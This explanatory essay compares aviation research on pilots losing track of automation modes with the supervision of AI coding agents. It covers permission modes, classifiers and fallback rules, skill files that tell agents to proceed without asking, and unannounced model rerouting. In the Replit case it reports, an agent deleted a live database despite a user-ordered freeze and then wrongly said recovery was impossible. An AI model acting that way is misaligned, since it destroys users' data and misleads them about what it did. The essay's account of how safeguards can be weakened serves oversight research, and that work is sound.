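# Cockpit mode-awareness research and the supervision of AI agents

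## What is mode awareness, and why did pilots lose it?

Mode awareness is a supervisor's knowledge of which state an automated system is in, what the system does in that state, and what will make it switch to another. The term comes from aviation. From the late 1980s, researchers studying pilots of newly computerised airliners found that experienced crews often lost track of what their automation was doing, and linked this confusion to at least two fatal crashes. People who direct AI agents also supervise automation, so the cockpit findings may apply to them.

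### From flying to supervising

A pilot who flies by hand moves the controls and feels the aircraft respond. In the airliners of the 1980s, a computer called the flight management system took over much of that work. It holds the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and can steer the aircraft from take-off through landing. Pilots called the new flight decks "glass cockpits" because screens had replaced most of the dials. Their job became choosing what the system should do, entering it, and checking that the system did it.

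Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's short conference summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described pilots as doing less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The equipment worked as advertised, and breakdowns were not the main source of the crews' concerns.

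Pilots lost track of modes partly because the newer systems gave them so many options. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers then at Ohio State University, counted at least five ways a pilot could tell one flight management system to change altitude. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes older automation as having a handful of modes, showing the current one in a fixed place, and changing mode only when the operator told it to. The newer systems had many modes, which interacted, and the indications were scattered over several displays. The systems could also change mode when the aircraft reached a preset altitude, or to keep it out of an unsafe condition.

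A mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets an input or pursues a goal. For example, an oven's single dial might set the temperature in one mode and the timer in another. If a cook turns the dial to 180 thinking the oven is in temperature mode, but it is in timer mode, they start a three-hour timer on a cold oven. This is a mode error, an action or omission that would be right if the system were in a different mode. When the cook finds the chicken raw an hour later, they experience an automation surprise, in which automation does something its supervisor did not expect or fails to do something the supervisor did expect.

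Sarter and Woods described an airliner with an equivalent of the dial, a small window in which pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they looked almost the same in the window. *Airbus A320-231*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a later crash, includes a list of automation incidents, one of which looks like this error. In July 1988, an A320 approaching Gatwick was supposed to follow a three-degree path but was in vertical speed mode, and it almost landed three miles short.

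Psychologists had developed the idea of mode error from devices such as word processors, which do nothing until someone presses a key. Sarter and Woods thought the idea too narrow for a machine that keeps acting, and sometimes changes mode, without a new instruction. They used "mode awareness" to mean the supervisor's continuing task of following and anticipating what such a machine does. Crews tend to find out late when they have failed at this task. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that crews generally noticed a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays.

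### The crash at Bangalore

On 14 February 1990, Indian Airlines Flight 605, an Airbus A320 from Bombay, crashed on a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore. Of the 146 people on board, 92 died, including both pilots. The weather was clear, and the engines and flight controls were working normally. Captain Fernandez was flying from the left seat, on the first of ten check flights for promotion to command. Captain Gopujkar, the check pilot, sat on the right and worked the panel pilots use to set the automation's targets.

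Fernandez had switched off the autopilot, but autothrust and the flight directors were still on. Autothrust sets engine power. The flight directors, one for each pilot, draw bars on the main display that show where to point the nose. On an approach to land, autothrust ought to be in speed mode, where it adds or removes power to hold the chosen speed while the pilot steers down the path to the runway. In OPEN DESCENT mode, the engines go to idle and stay there, and the only way to keep up speed is to lower the nose. Airliners routinely descend from cruising height this way. But close to the ground, a pilot who needs to stretch the glide to reach the runway will raise the nose and lose speed.

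Sarter and Woods listed three ways into OPEN DESCENT:

- The pilot selects a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob.
- The pilot pulls the speed knob while the aircraft is in another mode, EXPEDITE.
- The pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude previously entered, when the automation is already levelling off to capture it.

The third way does not require the pilot to pull a knob or request a descent mode. Sarter and Woods held it responsible at Bangalore. On their reading, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude. He therefore had no reason to think that changing that target would change the mode, or to watch the mode annunciations, the display labels that show which mode is active. The altitudes in the FAA's account fit this reading. Investigators believed that the check pilot had earlier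 set a target of 3,300 feet above sea level, and the levelling-off phase began at about 3,500 feet.

The FAA's reconstruction from the flight recorder gives the last 38 seconds as follows. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Height above ground (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 600 | 136 | The automation begins to level off |
| 35 | 512 | not given | Fernandez asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute; autothrust leaves speed mode |
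| 24 | 300 | 125 | Gopujkar remarks that they are in idle open descent |
| 14 | 200 | 118 | The engines are still at idle |
| 7 | 125 | 106 | Fernandez: "Hey, we are going down" |

By then a protection system had already commanded full power, and Fernandez pushed the thrust levers forward as well. The engines needed about eight seconds to reach full power from idle.

Two details in Sarter and Woods's version do not match this record. They wrote that the automation descended too steeply in order to hold its speed without power. But a pilot was flying by hand, and the aircraft lost speed while its rate of descent stayed unremarkable until the last few seconds. They also wrote that the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact. On the voice recording, Gopujkar names it 24 seconds before impact: "You are descending on idle open descent, ha, all this time." Their source was a June 1990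 trade magazine article, published about five months before the official report reached the Indian government, so the errors are understandable. The timing error matters, though, because with 24 seconds left the crew had time to save the aircraft.

What they did next shows that mode awareness involves more than knowing a mode's name. With the autopilot off, they could have quickly left OPEN DESCENT by switching off both flight directors, which returns autothrust to speed mode. Switching off only one changes nothing except that pilot's display. Fernandez switched off his own. Gopujkar pointed out that the other was still on, and it stayed on. The inquiry thought that one of the pilots had probably tried to switch it off and failed. About ten seconds before impact, Gopujkar asked whether the autopilot was still engaged, which it was not. Neither man had mentioned the speed. They knew which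 mode they were in, but they do not seem to have understood what it was doing to the aircraft, and they did not manage to change it.

The official inquiry mainly blamed the pilots. Bhat (1990), the High Court judge who led it, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the probable cause was their failure to realize how grave the situation was and push the throttles forward, "in spite of knowing that the plane was in idle/open descent mode". The government accepted this finding and sharpened the wording to say that the pilots failed to monitor their speed, probably because they were busy trying to find out why the plane was in that mode.

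The judge also criticised the aircraft's design. The *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, reproduces all 85 findings from 1990 with the government's replies. No warning sounded if autothrust took the engines to idle during an approach. The display showed OPEN DESCENT in green, as it would if nothing were wrong, even just short of the runway. The A320's thrust levers don't move when autothrust changes the power, so pilots could not see or feel the power drop through them and had to read it off a gauge. The government passed the complaints about colour and levers to Airbus, adding that a conference of A320 operators had supported the fixed levers. It rejected a proposed alert for low thrust on final approach, on the ground that too many warnings would confuse a crew at the critical moment. It also rejected as unnecessary proposals to make low thrust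 stand out more on the engine gauges.

Airbus changed the design in two relevant ways. The inquiry had recommended that turning the altitude knob during levelling off should no longer change the mode unless the pilot also pulled the knob, and the government replied that this change was already under way. Airbus had also introduced a modification that returns autothrust to speed mode when speed falls to the lowest selectable value. These changes do not prove that the design was at fault, since a manufacturer may fix whatever it can after a crash, but they suggest that Airbus drew lessons beyond the need for pilots to watch their speed.

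### Four questions and two causes

Wiener liked to say that crews of highly automated aircraft asked three questions more than any others: what the system was up to, the reason for it, and what would come next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" They later collected remarks from pilots and heard all four questions again, along with complaints such as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

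Of the four, Bangalore best illustrates the last. Bhat's court examined 35 witnesses and 173 exhibits but could not establish what had put the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT. The government favoured the explanation that Gopujkar, asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute, had turned the wrong one of two neighbouring knobs and selected an *altitude* of 700 feet, far below the runway. A witness from Airbus thought that he had started to wind the altitude up towards 6,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and then flicked it back down too far. Two of the court's own assessors objected that this would have left a surge in the recorded engine commands, which they could not find. The flight recorder did not store what the pilots had selected on the panel, so nobody could settle the question. If the government was right, the first mistake was a slip of the hand, not a mode error. But the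 slip was dangerous only because of the mode. A few seconds earlier, turning the knob would not have affected the engines until somebody pulled it.

Drawing on accidents, incident reports and a simulator experiment with twenty airline pilots, Sarter and Woods traced the loss of mode awareness to two causes. The first is "buggy" mental models, meaning that the supervisor's understanding of how the modes work and affect one another has gaps or errors. The second is opaque indications. The displays give the automation's status as a kind of raw data, and the supervisor has to work out from them what the automation is doing and is about to do. Sarter and Woods held designers responsible for both, because designers had created the need for new knowledge without providing ways to acquire it, and had left pilots to interpret the displays when they were busiest. (Woods and Sarter later adopted Wiener's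 phrase for such designs, "clumsy automation".) The two causes also reinforce each other, since a pilot whose displays reveal little about the automation gets few chances to discover that his understanding of it is wrong.

Both seem to have contributed to the Bangalore crash, though the evidence is better for the first. A bulletin in the A320's operating manual, dated April 1989, had warned that speed could fall in this way if a pilot in open descent did not follow the flight director, and it singled out visual approaches, the kind Fernandez was flying. The bulletin was issued ten months before the crash, but neither pilot used its warning. The evidence for opaque indications is more mixed. The levers, the green label and the absence of a warning all support that explanation, but the inquiry also called the A320's low-speed display excellent and its speed trend arrow "compelling". Both pilots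 had the most important information in front of them. Woods and Sarter would answer that such accidents always look this way afterwards, to someone who already knows which indication mattered. That is a fair warning about hindsight, but the speed display was still not obscure, and the mode label had evidently been clear enough for Gopujkar to read.

Sarter and Woods also distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is a wrong action, like the cook's turn of the dial. It is the only kind of mode error that matters with a simple device, which does nothing until somebody touches it. Automation that keeps acting by itself also makes errors of omission possible, in which the supervisor fails to intervene and the system continues doing the wrong thing. The Bangalore crash involved both kinds of error, a turn of a knob and then about 25 seconds in which nobody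 touched the thrust levers. Bhat attributed the entire crash to what the pilots "did not do" in those seconds. A researcher who focuses first on the turn of the knob will spend more time on the design of the panel.

### Language models, agents and the people who supervise them

A language model is a program that generates text by continuing a passage. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, then on examples and scores that favour useful answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and these normally stay fixed during use. Given a passage, the model computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this with the longer passage. An assistant, in the everyday sense, is a language model that answers a person in conversation.

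A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. It includes the person's request and, usually, standing instructions from the company that built the product, the earlier part of the conversation, and any attached documents. The model has no other record of the task, so a fact that is neither in the context nor learned in training cannot affect the answer. Contexts also have a maximum length. When one fills up, the surrounding software may drop the oldest parts or replace them with a summary.

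An agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps to carry out a task for someone. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software called the harness turns that text into actions. The harness also gives the model its tools, permissions, settings and instructions. Programmers write the harness by hand, unlike the billions of numbers that make up the model.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout page rejects some postcodes and to fix the problem. The harness puts the request and a list of available tools into the context. The model outputs a line of text requesting a search of the shop's files. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, and adds the results to the context. The model then outputs a request to open one of the files, later a proposed correction, and then a command to test it. Each time, the harness carries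 out the request and adds the outcome to the context. The loop may run for two minutes or many hours, until the model produces a final answer instead of another request or the owner stops it.

Some of those steps can do damage, so most harnesses have a permission mode, a setting that determines which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. In a strict mode, the harness pauses for approval before every file change. In a looser mode, it pauses only before certain commands, or not at all.

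The shop owner is the supervisor here, the person who directs, watches and can stop the system. The owner describes the task, picks the permission mode, and then approves or refuses actions when the harness asks. Meanwhile, the owner can read the running list of what the agent has done and any explanation the model has produced, and can type a correction or press stop. At the end somebody has to decide whether the checkout page works, and an owner who cannot read code will have to do that by trying a few postcodes.

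## Do AI agents have hidden modes?

The permission mode that a shop owner picks for an agent is a mode in the same sense as OPEN DESCENT. Programmers wrote and named it, and it changes what happens when the model requests a given action. The model itself has no such modes, because nobody wrote a "careful" or "hasty" state into its parameters, though its behaviour can vary by about that much. A supervisor has to keep track of both the harness and the model, but has a list of modes only for the harness.

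In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found that most of the code sits outside the basic loop of model output and tool use, in parts such as a permission system with seven modes and a five-layer process for managing context. They could count the permission modes because programmers had written each one, but nobody can inspect the underlying Claude model in the same way to count any modes it may have.

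The model's behaviour still depends on the harness, including parts of it that few people would call modes. *ShellBench* (2026) ran the same models on everyday tasks in five harnesses. All eleven models with complete results read more file text in Claude Code than their own average across harnesses. The increase was 61%, and they also rewrote their answers 53% more often. The choice of harness had little effect on how often they passed, so a supervisor who looked only at the finished work would probably have missed the difference.

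Harness settings also affect what a supervisor can do about a failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents and concluded that what people could see, stop and undo depended heavily on the agent's configuration, as well as on the model. But they could sort the incidents only into low and high autonomy, because the reports rarely recorded details such as which actions needed approval. Without those details, nobody knows how many agent failures began with a supervisor who was wrong about the mode. The Bangalore inquiry had the same problem, because the flight recorder did not store the pilots' selections.

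### What each permission mode allows

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, one fewer than Liu and colleagues counted in an earlier version of the code.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that only read |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands (including deletion) inside the working folder |
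| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that a classifier approves; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything that the classifier does not block |
| Don't ask | Whatever runs freely in Manual, plus actions the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier |

The classifier is a second model that checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, hard to reverse, or beyond what the user asked for. Reading files and editing them inside the working folder mostly skip this check. If the classifier blocks too many actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic began making auto the default mode in August 2026, and in current versions it is the default for everyone who works in a terminal. Users who never changed the setting now supervise an agent that asks for approval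 much less often than it did in July.

A status bar shows the name of the mode, such as "plan mode on", but what the mode allows is less obvious. In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic, it does not enforce this block if the user started a terminal session with bypass mode available. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit goes through. This can happen even if the user has never switched to bypass mode, because one start-up option only adds it to the list of available modes. The documentation gives the same label for plan mode whether or not Claude Code enforces the block.

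Plan mode also allows a mode error like the one with the oven dial. Pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next permission mode, so it is the usual way to leave plan mode. But if a finished plan is awaiting an answer, the same keys approve it and the agent starts editing, so a user trying to abandon the plan can authorise it by mistake. Anthropic advises pressing Esc first.

What a mode allows can also change with an update, even if the mode's name stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the classifier, which by default blocked pushing directly to the main branch (uploading changes to the copy of the code that everyone else works from). By November 2026 Anthropic had put such pushes on the list of actions that auto mode allows by default, though the classifier still checks what they contain.

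Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead uses two separate settings. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach. It has three levels: reading only, writing within the project's folder, and full access. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limit. The approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for permission. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never. The user can also have a model review those requests instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

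This arrangement seems easier to reason about because each setting controls one thing, though three sandboxes and three approval policies make nine combinations. The same mode name can mean different things in different products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent in Codex's Auto preset works freely inside the project folder and asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. A person who moves from Codex to Claude Code and relies on the name would expect approval requests that mostly don't appear.

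Users of either product can also choose the model and its reasoning effort, which sets how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it acts. These settings change how the agent pursues a goal, so they count as modes on the definition used here, even though they grant no permissions. Researchers report each setting separately. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), which used Claude Code to trace bugs to the changes that introduced them, gives the model as Claude Sonnet 5, the effort as high and the permission mode as "don't ask". The researchers also made the files read-only instead of relying on the permission mode alone to prevent changes. Claude Code gave them no way to control the randomness in the model's choice of words, so two runs with identical settings could differ.

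The choice of model can also change the mode a session starts in. Some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, do not support auto mode. If a user selects one of them, a session that would have started in auto starts in Manual.

### One rule with several meanings

Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular actions, and a rule's effect may depend on the permission mode. One such rule, `Bash(python:*)`, allows Claude Code to run any command that begins with "python" through Bash, its tool for running commands. The rule is broader than it sounds because these commands can run Python scripts, which can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. It therefore permits nearly anything that the model can write as a script.

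Suppose the shop owner added the rule in June, in Manual mode, after a morning of approving the same harmless script. Python scripts then ran without a prompt. In August the owner switched to auto mode, where Claude Code sets aside rules as broad as this one because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a single test command, stay in force. For the next three months, the classifier checked the owner's Python scripts.

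In November the owner wants to approve every step of some delicate work on customer records. Anthropic recommends the stricter Manual mode for sensitive work, so the owner presses Shift+Tab once to switch from auto, and the status bar changes to "manual mode on". The switch also brings the rule from June back into force, so Python scripts now run without a prompt and without the classifier's check, which was their only safeguard in auto mode.

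In don't ask mode, the same line determines whether a script runs at all, because the harness blocks anything the user has not approved in advance. In bypass mode, the line has no effect because the script would run anyway.

The cockpit equivalent is the window in which nearly the same digits meant a rate of descent in one mode and an angle in another. If anything, the agent's version is harder to notice. The digits looked slightly different in each mode, whereas Claude Code leaves the settings file untouched, so the rule reads the same whether or not it applies. The pilot had also just entered the digits and would soon feel the result, while the shop owner wrote the rule five months earlier and may have no reason to look at it now. Anthropic had a good reason for the design and documents it openly. The `/permissions` command lists the user's rules, but this helps users who suspect that an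 old rule is the problem much more than those who have forgotten that the rule exists.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Rules like the shop owner's are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had manually created a rule that allows some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the one for Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had made rules, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had in effect allowed Claude Code to run almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

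Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only on isolated machines where the agent cannot do much harm. Some of the bypass sessions may have run on such machines, but the figures do not separate them.

Anthropic counted settings but did not ask people whether they remembered them, so its figures don't measure forgetting. It also published the figures to argue for auto mode, which gave it a reason to stress how loosely people use the alternative. Still, the design makes forgetting easy. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a file edit, the permission expires at the end of the session, but for a shell command, Anthropic notes, it applies permanently to that command in that project. A user who learned what the phrase means from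 file edits would expect permission for a shell command to expire with the session too. Once a user accepts the warning about bypass mode, later sessions normally don't show it.

At Bangalore, too, an earlier altitude entry determined what a later turn of the knob would do. An agent's user can also enter something that changes the effect of later inputs, and can leave it in place for months.

### Instructions not to ask

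Some permissions come from people the user has never met. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads into its context when a task matches the skill's description. Programmers copy skills from one another, usually as plain text files. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They looked for lines that reduce a person's control over the agent, such as instructions to proceed without asking.

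They used 36 search patterns to find 1.37 million candidate lines, labelled 2,097 by hand, and trained a program to classify the rest. About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, contained at least one line that loosened control. Nearly three times as many contained a line that tightened it. Of the loosening lines in the hand-labelled sample:

- 34% used command options that suppress prompts.
- 27% dispensed with the user's confirmation.
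- 16% directed the agent to keep going where it might otherwise stop.

Most had innocent purposes, such as letting a test run without interruption. But 70% applied unconditionally, so an instruction that made sense for an automated test would also apply to a shop's live website. Compared with similar skills, those that ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such lines.

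A loosening line can act like an unannounced mode change. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only because an instruction asks for them. In Manual mode, the harness still shows its own prompts even if a written instruction tells the agent not to ask. But if the owner has only asked the agent in writing to show every database change first, an instruction in a skill to proceed without asking contradicts that request within the same context. The model may follow either one, and the status bar stays the same. Among the loosening lines that people copied most, the most common kind told the agent to act without reporting what it had done, which removes information that a supervisor would need to notice the change.

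The exact total is uncertain, but it is more likely to be above 88,000 than below it. When Sanko and Tian tested their program, about 30% of the lines it flagged as loosening were not loosening, and it missed 39% of the lines that were. The search patterns probably missed others. Sanko and Tian estimate that they found only about a third of all loosening lines, though the share could be anywhere from 14% to 75%. More importantly, they studied the text of skills and did not test whether agents obey it.

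Searching for suspicious phrases is not enough to find these lines. In an example Sanko and Tian constructed, "push without confirmation" loosens the user's control under the heading "Workflow" but tightens it under "Never". The two security scanners they tested often confused these kinds of lines. In most configurations, about a quarter of the scanners' warnings flagged lines that protected the user's control.

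### The freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-industry company SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit that creates software from a user's description. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze, meaning that it was to make no changes (SFist, 2025). Wang and colleagues quote the agent's later message that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

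The code freeze does not seem to have been "active", since it apparently consisted of sentences in the model's context. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was still working on a planning and chat-only mode, according to HackerNoon, so the obvious way to enforce a freeze did not yet exist. Replit apps also used one database for both development and live customer data, so the agent could access the live records. Two days after posting about the deletion, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze and failed. He wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, in a post quoted in a news report held by the AI Incident Database.

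The cockpit has no good equivalent. The Bangalore pilots were confused about their automation, but the autopilot that one of them asked about was a real device that was either on or off. A pilot who announces a freeze to an autopilot gets no reply and is unlikely to think that anything has happened. A language model can reply in fluent English and keep referring to the freeze as though it were a setting. Its text then resembles a mode annunciation, but there is no mode behind it. Lemkin had in mind a mode that did not exist, and he made something like a mode error by letting the agent keep working, which would have been reasonable if the system had been frozen.

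Lemkin was misled about the harness a second time when the agent's output stated that the database was beyond recovery. He believed it, but Replit had a rollback function, which worked when he tried it. The Stack pointed out that the company's quick-start documentation described this function. Lemkin can fairly be criticized for not looking it up, but not for failing to find a setting for the freeze, since there seems to have been none. Both errors came from treating the model as an authority on the software around it, which a supervisor who cannot read code will often be tempted to do.

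Replit then built some of the missing mechanisms. Within days it introduced separate databases for development and live data, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. It later added a Plan Mode in which the agent does not change the code.

Models follow written instructions much of the time, but even emphatic instructions can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from Claude Code users, including one whose agent repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than thirty pages of rules and a skill that required permission first. Complaints cannot show how often this happens, because users rarely report when an agent obeys.

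Claude Code now has a way to enforce some instructions given in conversation, but only in some modes. In auto mode, if the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the ban. The classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation at each check, not from a stored rule, so the ban is lost if the harness shortens the conversation and drops that message. Bypass mode has no classifier, so only the model's compliance prevents a push. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode, including bypass.

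The user can change the permission mode only by pressing the keys or using the menu, not by asking for it in the chat.

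## What happens when the system changes state without a command?

An airliner's automation changes mode when a pilot orders it to, when the aircraft reaches a target set earlier, or when it nears a limit the designers do not want it to cross. The last two are uncommanded transitions, meaning that the supervisor did not directly order them. AI agents have the same triggers. The company that makes an agent can also change it while people are using it, which mostly does not happen with airliners.

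### Targets and limits in the cockpit

On every flight, the automation changes modes as the aircraft nears or reaches its targets. A pilot who selects a climb to 10,000 feet expects the automation to switch to a levelling-off mode shortly before that height, and then to a mode that holds it. The pilot does not command either switch, but both follow from the altitude selected and happen at predictable points.

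Limits are harder to anticipate, because a pilot may go for months without reaching one. Suppose the crew of a Boeing 737 selects a climb of 3,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The autopilot moves the nose to hold that rate, and the engines add power to hold the speed. If the engines can sustain only 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft gets the rest of the climb by slowing down. At 290 knots it would lose about two-thirds of a knot every second, so a margin of 60 knots above the minimum speed would last about a minute and a half. When the aircraft reaches the minimum, the automation switches to level change mode. The engines stay at climb power, but the autopilot now moves the nose to hold the speed, so the rate of climb drops to what the engines can sustain.

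The switch keeps the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings can no longer produce enough lift. It also cancels the crew's request for 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft is still climbing towards the altitude they selected, so little looks wrong, but they may cross the next point on their route too low.

In 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 over Luxembourg went through nearly the reverse transition. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes the US accident report, which found that the captain may have pulled the speed knob as well as turning it while entering a speed of 320 knots. Pulling it would have switched the engines from a fixed power setting to holding a speed. With the engines holding the speed, the autopilot stopped using the nose to do so and reverted to vertical speed mode, probably without the captain knowing. It then kept raising the nose to maintain a climb rate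 that the engines could not support at that altitude, and the aircraft stalled.

Events outside the aircraft can trigger a transition too. Rosenkrans also reports that in December 2007 a Boeing 737-700 hit another aircraft's wake, which caused the automation to leave the mode that was turning the 737 to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course.

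Pilots could hardly have learned all the rules behind such changes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a NASA study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an aircraft with 289 rules for switching between vertical modes. The training material covered fewer than half of them. The article also describes a crew who selected a mode that would take over only once the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of its planned track. The aircraft never got that close, and the crew probably did not realise that the mode had not taken over.

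### When an agent reaches a limit

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit. When its classifier blocks an action, the model usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. According to Anthropic, the harness falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. As with the climbing 737, the designers decided in advance when a mode has stopped working and what should replace it.

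The user does not order this change but will probably notice it soon, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. It may be harder to understand why the change happened. Someone returning to the screen sees a request to approve one command and may not know that the classifier has just refused three others.

Old permission rules could make the fallback riskier, because broad rules, such as the shop owner's rule for Python scripts, take effect again when the user switches out of auto mode. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether the fallback counts as such a switch. If it does, an agent could start running Python scripts without any check just after the classifier had stopped it three times.

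OpenAI gave users much less information when it rerouted Codex requests. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex with classifiers to detect signs of cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that these measures might affect developers doing legitimate security work. Some of them got answers from a different model. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* identifies the replacement as the less capable GPT-5.2, but this machine-written summary of OpenAI's documentation is a weak source.

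At first, Codex did not tell users when this happened. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user pasted what reads like the company's own explanation, which said OpenAI planned to add notifications of rerouting. The same user complained that "your choice is not really your choice". At the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised people who suspected rerouting to run a test command and look for the model's name in the output, which doesn't help users who have no such suspicion.

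OpenAI later made the change visible. For some GPT-5.6 requests, it shows a message that extra safety checks may take time and offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable. A user who accepts has commanded the change. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers' own software may instead get an explicit error when it calls the models. The software can then stop rather than continue with a weaker model.

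ChatGPT users had been in a similar position in September 2025, when OpenAI was testing a system that could pass a message to a different model if the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users were not otherwise notified. They also could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

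In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex dates OpenAI's first mention of the system to a post on 2 September, more than three weeks before users discovered the switching. The post presented the system as a measure for "acute distress", but Lex's tests suggested that harmless personal messages often triggered it too. Someone who had read the post would therefore still not have expected a switch in an ordinary conversation.

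Asking which model is active is a poor substitute for a mode annunciation. The system routed each message separately, so the question could go to a different model from the one that handled the message that made the user suspicious. Lex also found that questions about the model's persona could trigger the switch, so asking might change which model replied.

These limits also differ from the cockpit's in whom they protect. The 737's reversion keeps the crew from stalling their own plane, and they presumably want it to work, whereas the Codex classifiers protect other people from the user. An attacker would want to know exactly what triggers the classifiers, so OpenAI has some reason to keep that vague. But this doesn't justify hiding the switch itself, and in later messages OpenAI tells users about the extra checks without revealing which words caused them.

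### When the maker changes the agent

In March 2026 Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force, 2026 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
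| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, and then, through a bug, on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort because the model sometimes worked on a problem for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company told users about the change in a dialog box. When they complained anyway, it added start-up notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. Anthropic then restored the higher default.

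The bug was much harder to find. A model's reasoning normally stays in its context, so at each step it has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because reloading it all was slow and expensive. Instead, the harness kept clearing it every turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do.

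Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product had all missed the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments also helped to hide it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause once they began looking.

The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing any harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of evaluations during the investigation.

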